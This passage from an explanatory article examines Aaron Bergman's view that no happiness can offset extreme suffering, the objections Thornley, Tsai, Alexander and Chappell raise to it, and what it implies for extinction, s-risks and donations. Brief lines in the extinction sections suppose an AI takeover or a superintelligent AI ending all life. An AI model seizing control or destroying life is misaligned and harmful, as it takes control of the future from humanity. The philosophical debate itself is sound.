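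Bergman also argues that if offsetting some suffering takes an enormous but finite amount of happiness, it is a fairly small step to say that it takes an infinite amount. Kwa disagreed and thought that even enormous finite amounts had strange consequences. An amount of 10^(10^10) could mean ten billion levels of pain, each ten times worse than the one below. It would then be right to give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 to save one person from a headache at level 10,000,000,010.

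### Where Bergman puts the line

Bergman has never settled on an exact threshold. In 2023 he guessed that happiness could offset the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but said that no amount of enjoyment of meat could offset factory farming. He was probably more than 70% confident of this, assuming his thesis was right, though he noted that he didn't know what it was like to be a factory-farmed pig. In 2025 his main example was an hour-long cluster headache. He admitted that putting the line at that intensity was somewhat arbitrary, and told Tsai that a probability distribution would be better than a single line.

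Tsai argued that a low line and a high line lead to quite different views. If a broken hip is above the line, preventing one matters more than any amount of happiness, and the view works much like negative utilitarianism. If only the worst imaginable torture is above it, much horrific suffering is below it, and Bergman would have to accept any amount of that suffering to prevent an hour of the torture.

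Bergman is also unsure whether happiness can offset very brief agony. He started the 2025 essay eager to insist that it could not offset even an instant of suffering above the line, but he lost confidence as he wrote. He thinks the first nanosecond with a hand on a hot frying pan may not feel like a nanosecond in the middle of an hour there. He also suspects that very short durations matter less even at equal intensity. But Tsai noted that if duration can determine whether a pain crosses the line, preventing one hour-long cluster headache might take priority over preventing a million five-minute ones.

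### Suffering just below the line

Wherever the line falls, it creates a problem for suffering just below it. Bergman has to say that no number of bad headaches is worse than an hour of agony, because otherwise happiness that offset the headaches would also offset the agony. The same reasoning applies when the milder suffering is only barely milder. If happiness can offset the suffering of any number of people just below the line, but not the suffering of one person above it, then that one person's suffering is worse than all of theirs combined. This follows from transitivity and independence, as long as independence applies to sums as well as gambles.

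Many people would accept that no number of trivial harms could be worse than one torture, though *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which Adelstein wrote under a pseudonym, defends the opposite view. Bergman's difficulty is that his view also implies that no number of pains almost as bad as the torture could be worse than it.

In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Alexander makes the point with a mugger who threatens to cause one person extreme suffering unless you inflict barely less extreme suffering on a million others. Bergman's view implies that you should agree, and that you should keep agreeing no matter how many times the mugger demands ten more victims. Alexander thinks this is much worse than the very repugnant conclusion, because in that conclusion the suffering at least comes with happiness.

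Bergman could avoid the mugging by letting smaller sufferings add up to an amount that happiness can't offset. Alexander's "sensitivity" objection is that tiny changes would then matter far too much. Suppose the total is just below the threshold, and you can bring great joy to millions of people if one person steps on a Lego brick. If that pain pushes the total over the threshold, you would have to refuse. Whether a jab with a paperclip is worth some ice cream could even depend on whether someone three galaxies away broke a leg. Bergman's pairs avoid this problem because ordinary pains never count towards S, but they are vulnerable to the mugging.

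Tsai asked Bergman to compare two sequences of lives. Option A has 70 years of suffering above the line, then a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. Option B has one hour less of that suffering, but all two trillion lives are spent in suffering just below the line. Bergman's view seems to favour B, and Tsai compared this result to an extreme form of the very repugnant conclusion. Bergman first suggested that some version of his theory might choose A while still refusing the torture bargain. But transitivity and independence rule this out for anyone who thinks happiness can offset suffering below the line.

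Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who comments on the forum as EJT, compared two worlds. One contains suffering just below the line and a population good enough to offset it. The other contains slightly worse suffering, just above the line, and a population n times better. On Bergman's view the first world is better no matter how large n is, even if the improvement means that people who would have died young live long lives instead. One commenter objected that there is no highest level below the line, just as there is no largest number below 5. Thornley replied that the argument needs only two pains that feel almost the same, such as burns from two fires at slightly different temperatures.

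Thornley also gave a version in which the probability changes gradually. It starts with a world where the milder suffering is certain. Each step replaces a one-in-a-million chance of that suffering with the same chance of the slightly worse suffering and makes the rest of the population vastly better off, which seems like an improvement. After a million steps, the worse suffering is certain. If every step was an improvement, the final world is better than the first, which was already better than nothing, so happiness has offset suffering above the line.

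This version works even if there is a large gap in feeling at the line. Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, which purport to show that no ranking of populations meets a few compelling conditions, assume that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. Lexical views can escape the theorems by denying that assumption. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, reworks the theorems for gambles over populations, where the assumption isn't needed. Bergman can still reject the first one-in-a-million step, as his denial of continuity requires, but he can't say that the step is large.

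### Bergman's reply and concession

Bergman told Alexander that saying a billion people just below the line suffer more in total than one person above it assumes the point they disagree about. He also said suffering just below the line would feel "extremely different" from suffering above it. As a rough analogy, if you start at 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, you never reach 0.2. In the same way, suffering could keep getting milder without ever becoming mild enough to offset.

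Bergman told Tsai that removing an arbitrarily small amount of suffering at the threshold makes no moral difference, because the compensation schedule approaches infinity there. This is a mistake, because the schedule is finite at every point below the threshold, however close. In the example, reducing the suffering from 5 to 4.999999 lowers the happiness needed to offset it from infinity to 4,999,999.

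To defend the line, Bergman therefore needs a small physical change to make an enormous difference to how suffering feels. In an apparent example from Tsai, people can tolerate water at 35°C for a long time but quickly find it unbearable above 40°C. But heat-sensitive nerve cells begin firing only at around 40°C, so the suffering might rise quite smoothly if we compared it with their activity instead of the water's temperature.

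Bergman called Thornley's and Tsai's examples the best objections to his view. After more thought, he wrote that he had "updated nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" towards being wrong about the metaphysical claim. He said the claim is more or less disproved if very small physical changes produce only very small changes in how suffering feels. He still found it strange that refusing 70 years of torture should commit the egoist to give up divine bliss for a barely noticeable relief. He recognized that this was motivated reasoning, but thought it was some evidence.

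Thornley suggested keeping the priority on extreme suffering without drawing a line past which suffering can't be offset. One could hold that a second of cluster headache takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset. In practice this would be close to Bergman's view, except that one could ignore a small enough chance of agony.

### Mogensen's argument

*The weight of suffering* reaches a similar conclusion without the egoist or the torture bargain. Mogensen ranks populations by the welfare of whole lives and relies on two main premises:

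1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. However many good lives are added to a population, the outcome is worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

He also assumes that one can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which is better.

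Suppose the number of tortured lives in the first premise is ten billion. If one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones, two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts the premise, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of a thousand. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

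The second premise implies that, however many excellent lives are added to a population, adding enough slightly bad lives with them makes the outcome worse than adding nobody. Replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. Therefore no number of excellent lives can compensate for one tortured life.

Bergman's pairs satisfy both premises. Mogensen does not say readers should accept the conclusion, partly because of what it seems to imply about extinction. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable would help only a little, because it would still follow that some number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for.

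Rejecting the second premise would mean that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen thinks this could matter for animals. American farms produced nearly nine billion meat chickens in 2007, and he thinks their lives, if not worth living, may be only slightly bad. If the second premise is true, enough such lives would outweigh even the best human lives.

The first premise is more plausible than the claim that Alexander's mugger exploits, because a slightly bad life is far less bad than a tortured one. But suppose a finite series of lives connects the two, each slightly worse than the last. If enough lives at each level are worse than one life at the next, then enough slightly bad lives are worse than any given number of tortured ones, and the first premise is false. Anyone who accepts the premise must either say at which level this comparison fails or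 deny that there is such a series. Mogensen's argument therefore has the same difficulty as Bergman's threshold.

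## What the view implies for extinction, the long-term future and AI

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the far-future effects of present actions matter more than all their other effects. The future could hold vastly more people than the present, and some present actions, such as lowering the risk of extinction, could predictably change how the future goes. They add that some other theories of value, such as those that give extra weight to the worst off, might strengthen the case.

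Bergman agrees that the far future matters most, but mainly because it may contain extreme suffering. He would judge a possible future more by whether any lives in it cross or come near the threshold than by how much happiness it holds. He therefore suspects that people should spend more on preventing extreme suffering, be more cautious about creating beings that can suffer, and take s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) seriously. He is especially worried about events that could lock in such suffering.

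Bergman gives only these general priorities. He names no specific project and doesn't compare work on s-risks with research on cluster headaches, for example. He writes that the practical implications could fill thousands of pages, and encourages his future self and others to write some of them. His theory also implies stronger priorities than the ones he gives. If no happiness can offset extreme suffering, a utilitarian should devote all spare resources to reducing it, not just a larger share.

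### Spreading life through space

In 2023, Bergman told Filan that creating suffering might in practice mean spreading wild animals, humans or sentient digital life through the universe, even if nothing went unusually wrong. He also gave the example of making a second Earth. He was inclined to think that the happiness on it could not make up for the suffering, if wild animals are counted. He was much more committed to the claim that some amount of suffering cannot be offset than to the claim that Earth contains that much.

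The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that the numbers could be so large because biological organisms or digital minds might settle space and use far more resources than Earth has. On some theories of consciousness digital minds could suffer, though philosophers dispute this. If a civilization has 10^20 lives and one in a trillion crosses Bergman's threshold, 100 million lives will contain extreme suffering. A standard total utilitarian would weigh them against the happiness of everyone else, but on Bergman's view an empty universe would be better.

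In a May 2023 post in *Aaron Bergman's Quick takes* (2022), a page of short forum posts, Bergman criticized a more optimistic argument from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill compares the best possible future, "eutopia", with the worst, "anti-eutopia". He thinks eutopia is much more likely, because people often pursue good things for their own sake, while bad outcomes are mostly side effects. He concludes that this difference in likelihood outweighs the fact that anti-eutopia would be more bad than eutopia would be good. Bergman found most of this compelling but thought it neglected the futures between these extremes, in which nobody directs resources towards either good or bad. Evolution still produces animals in those futures, and he thinks wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. He expected human expansion to add to their suffering, because it would bring energy, water,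 DNA and computing power to new places.

Any total utilitarian who shares Bergman's view of wild animals' lives could accept this criticism without accepting a threshold. But it depends on what settlers would do, and a civilization that could cross space might also be able to leave wild animals behind.

### The objection that the view favours ending all life

If the future always carries some risk of extreme suffering, Bergman's view seems to imply that having no future would be better. Alexander makes this objection in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*. For example, a future might have 10^20 units of happiness and a one-in-a-billion chance of a single case of extreme suffering. In Bergman's pairs, its expected value is (0.000000001, 10^20), which is worse than an empty future at (0, 0).

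Bergman answers in the 2025 essay that other theories share the implication, since standard utilitarianism also favours ending the world if every alternative is worse. He thinks a painless end to all sentience would obviously be preferable if the only other option were a thousand people tortured forever, with no happiness at all. This reply only partly answers the objection. It shows that a reasonable theory can sometimes prefer annihilation, but standard utilitarianism does so only when the future is bad on balance, whereas Bergman's view does so even when the future is wonderful apart from a tiny risk of agony.

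His other replies address the danger that someone might act on the view. He isn't certain that he is right, and there may be moral constraints he has missed. He also values cooperation and compromise with people whose values differ from his, even when he thinks they are mistaken.

He argues that irreversible acts call for extra caution because of the unilateralist's curse. If ten people independently consider such an act and nine correctly decide that it would do harm, the tenth can still go ahead. He wants safeguards such as broad agreement among thoughtful observers or arrangements that stop anyone from acting alone. All this gives someone who holds this view good reasons not to try to end the world, but it doesn't make the world's survival the better outcome.

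Bergman thinks nobody can end all sentience and keep it from returning, a more practical point that he believes people greatly underrate. Without humans there would still be wild animals, and if all life on Earth died, it could evolve again. There may also be aliens. Persuading people not to have children would mostly leave the next generation to those who want them, and one surviving community of a thousand could repopulate the planet. An AI takeover would not end suffering either. It would put "a different, plausibly morally worse agent" in control of the future and of digital minds.

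Bergman admits this is "suspiciously convenient", but thinks it is true. He also accepts that a naive reading of his theory could recommend destroying the universe if people knew how to do it and were sure it would reduce extreme suffering overall. He compares this to standard utilitarianism recommending a trillion lives of agony for the sake of enough mildly satisfied pigeons. He says nobody can actually do either, so people should debate the theories on their merits.

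But the view can have troubling implications even without total annihilation. Someone who holds it compares expected amounts of extreme suffering, so they still have to ask whether there would be more of it with humans or without them. Humans might spread suffering through space, but they may also be the only beings who could relieve the suffering of wild animals. An AI that took over might create more suffering than humans would, or less. Bergman gives no estimate for either question.

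### Chappell's four futures

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who co-wrote the textbook Alexander used, replied that the objection is about which outcome would be ideal, not about what anyone can do. He accepted that people can't end all life, though he thought a future superintelligent AI might be able to. To explain why people's inability to do it didn't matter, he imagined a theory of death that implies killing him in his sleep wouldn't harm him. He said this implication would be a serious problem for the theory even if he were invincible.

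Chappell found two of the view's implications incredible. One is that annihilation would be better than any realistic future, even a broadly utopian one. The other is that if a single being ever suffers beyond the threshold, everyone should regret that the universe existed, whatever happens to anyone else.

Bergman agreed that the first implication was counterintuitive but didn't think it was overwhelming evidence against his view. He asked whether annihilation would seem as bad if a whole society chose it unanimously, after long deliberation that considered what future people would want. People's horror at the idea might partly be horror at the use of force. He readily accepted the second implication and said that standard utilitarianism shares it, since one being could suffer enough to outweigh everything else. Chappell answered that on the standard view enough benefits to others can always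 outweigh finite suffering. Chappell is right, because on that view one being's finite suffering can make the universe bad only if there isn't enough happiness elsewhere.

To test the idea about force, Chappell described four futures in which nobody imposes anything on anyone:

| Future | What everyone agrees on | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Annihilation would be better than a mostly happy future | A freak black hole swallows Earth before anyone notices |
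| A2 | Annihilation would be better than a mostly happy future | People stop reproducing and die out, but a laboratory accident creates new humans, who go on to have a mostly happy future |
| B1 | The future is worth having despite some severe suffering | A freak black hole swallows Earth before anyone notices |
| B2 | The future is worth having despite some severe suffering | A broadly utopian but imperfect future follows |

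Chappell ranks them B2, A2, A1, B1, from best to worst. He thinks any theory that ranks either black hole above B2 deserves almost no credence. Bergman's pairs rank both black holes above B2, as long as B2 contains some extreme suffering and all life is on Earth.

Since nobody uses force in B1, horror at force can't explain why most people would prefer B2. Respect for people's wishes might explain part of that preference, because everyone in B1 wanted to go on. That explanation doesn't apply to A1 and A2, where everyone thought annihilation would be better. Chappell still prefers A2, but readers may have weaker intuitions about it.

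Chappell thought a "variable value" theory might keep some of what attracts Bergman to his view without favouring annihilation. On this theory, enough benefits can make up for any harm when the alternative is no population at all. But once people have enough benefits, more can't make up for certain harms. A flourishing civilization with some torture could then be better than an empty world, but it would be wrong to accept more torture for more luxury. Chappell was not sure such a theory could work.

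The variable-value theory would at least require giving up ordinary summation. On that theory, adding a package of one tortured life and billions of happy ones could improve an empty world but make a flourishing one worse. If value were a sum, the package would add the same amount to both. Bergman thought the theory was promising as a compromise between people with different values, but not as an account of what is morally true. He would rather find the correct theory first and add safeguards afterwards.

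### Uncertainty between moral theories

Bergman's appeal to moral uncertainty depends on how one should act when unsure which theory is right. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill imagined being evenly split between classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, and strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. He said the natural way of comparing the two theories gives suffering twice its usual weight. If an outcome contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, its classical value is H − S and its negative utilitarian value is −S. The average is 0.5H − S, so it takes two units of happiness to offset one of suffering.

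In October 2022 Bergman objected that this method is not neutral, because adding up the two theories' verdicts is already a classical utilitarian way of thinking. He imagined a "suffering-focused twin" of MacAskill who starts from the same even split. The twin concludes that happiness should get twice its usual weight, but that this changes nothing, because severe enough suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. The doubling is arbitrary, since averaging the two theories doesn't produce it. But Bergman is right that MacAskill's result depends on putting both theories on one scale where happiness can offset suffering.

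Averaging can have the opposite bias if Bergman's own theory replaces strict negative utilitarianism. Suppose someone has 1% confidence in his pairs and 99% in classical utilitarianism, and puts the classical values in the second place of each pair. One case of extreme suffering then adds 0.01 to the first place, which no amount of happiness can offset, so Bergman's theory would determine almost everything despite the person's 1% confidence in it.

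Bergman proposed imagining a negotiation over real outcomes between the theories. He expected that some of a person's resources, perhaps half, would then go to what negative utilitarianism recommends, though he had not thought about it enough to be sure. He repeated the proposal to Chappell in 2025 and said the general problem was extremely hard and not "solved".

Chappell also preferred bargaining to averaging. But he thought that someone more than 50% confident in a view that favours annihilation would still prefer annihilation, because the majority view would win. That follows if the bargain is just a majority vote on this question. A bargain over many issues could instead give the suffering-focused view more money for preventing extreme suffering in exchange for dropping annihilation, which nobody can bring about anyway. This would fit Bergman's mild practical priorities well, but it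 would not answer Chappell's objection about which outcome is ideal.

### Chocolate or vanilla

Thornley raised the ice-cream example, in which the slightest difference in the risk of agony matters more than taste. He thought it meant that people should basically never consider how happy their choices would make them. A defender could say that working out such risks wastes time, or that small pleasures help people keep working to reduce suffering, though the pleasure would then matter only because it helped to prevent agony.

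One commenter suggested that the problem is less serious if probabilities are imprecise. Nobody knows such tiny risks exactly, so vanilla's might be anywhere from one to three in a trillion and chocolate's from two to five. Neither flavour is clearly safer, so you can choose the one you like more.

This solution causes trouble when there is a third flavour. Suppose strawberry's risk is between four and six in a trillion, and you like strawberry best, then chocolate, then vanilla. You would choose chocolate over vanilla and strawberry over chocolate, because the ranges overlap and taste decides. But you would choose vanilla over strawberry, because it is clearly safer. Your preferences go in a circle, and someone could exploit you by charging for each swap. A more careful rule might avoid this, but Bergman would still have to accept that some risks are not comparable, even though he insists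 that all outcomes are comparable.

Imprecision could also change what the view implies about human extinction. Nobody can say with much precision whether extinction would lead to more or less extreme suffering, given wild animals, possible aliens and the effects of AI. If the estimated ranges for extinction and survival overlap, the choice could depend on happiness, as it does with ice cream, and the view might imply that survival is better for the usual utilitarian reasons. It would still imply that annihilation is better if annihilation were certain to reduce extreme suffering.

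### Animals, donations and OpenAI

Bergman's advice about money mostly doesn't depend on his claim about extreme suffering. One exception is a prediction market he ran in 2023 on where he should donate given his values. He included longtermism among those values, though without the other beliefs that usually come with it, and called the claim that some suffering can't be offset perhaps his biggest departure from standard total utilitarianism. He gave some weight to the market's answers, even though people bet with play money.

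In October 2023 Bergman recommended looking into eradicating the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat mammals and birds alive. He was impressed by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate that about a billion animals suffer this way each year, which would total 10^15 over a million years. Esvelt compared this with the roughly 10^13 chickens and pigs that another century of factory farming would involve. He concluded that eradication matters more for animals than preventing that century of factory farming, unless life on a factory farm is at least a hundred times worse than being eaten by maggots.

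That comparison works for a standard utilitarian, but Bergman's threshold could change the result. If only one of the two kinds of suffering passes the threshold, preventing that kind takes priority regardless of the numbers. Bergman also thought eradication was urgent if humans might go extinct or lose control of the future within ten years, since they might not be able to carry it out later. In this argument, human survival matters because humans can reduce suffering.

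His case for funding animal welfare relies on more widely shared principles. In August 2024 he complained that few donors in effective altruism give mainly to whatever they think is best. He noted that Open Philanthropy, a major funder, still gave most of its money to human health and development, and linked to an argument for giving most of its near-term funding to animals. A commenter replied that such donors may disagree with him about what does the most good. Bergman had also asked why the EA Animal Welfare Fund made so few small grants. Of its 250 grants, 9 were under $10,000, compared with 132 of 429 at the Long-Term Future Fund. Commenters suggested that animal charities already had good projects and mainly needed money to carry them out.

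His posts about AI companies and investments don't mention extreme suffering either. In October 2024 he urged Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, to sue the company over a plan to free its main business from the control of its non-profit board. He wanted the lawsuit to delay the plan, win money for good causes and discourage others from taking advantage of donors. In 2023 he had suggested investing money meant for the world's poorest people, perhaps in technology shares, and spending it on them later. He reasoned that they own almost no shares and might otherwise gain nothing from growth driven by AI.
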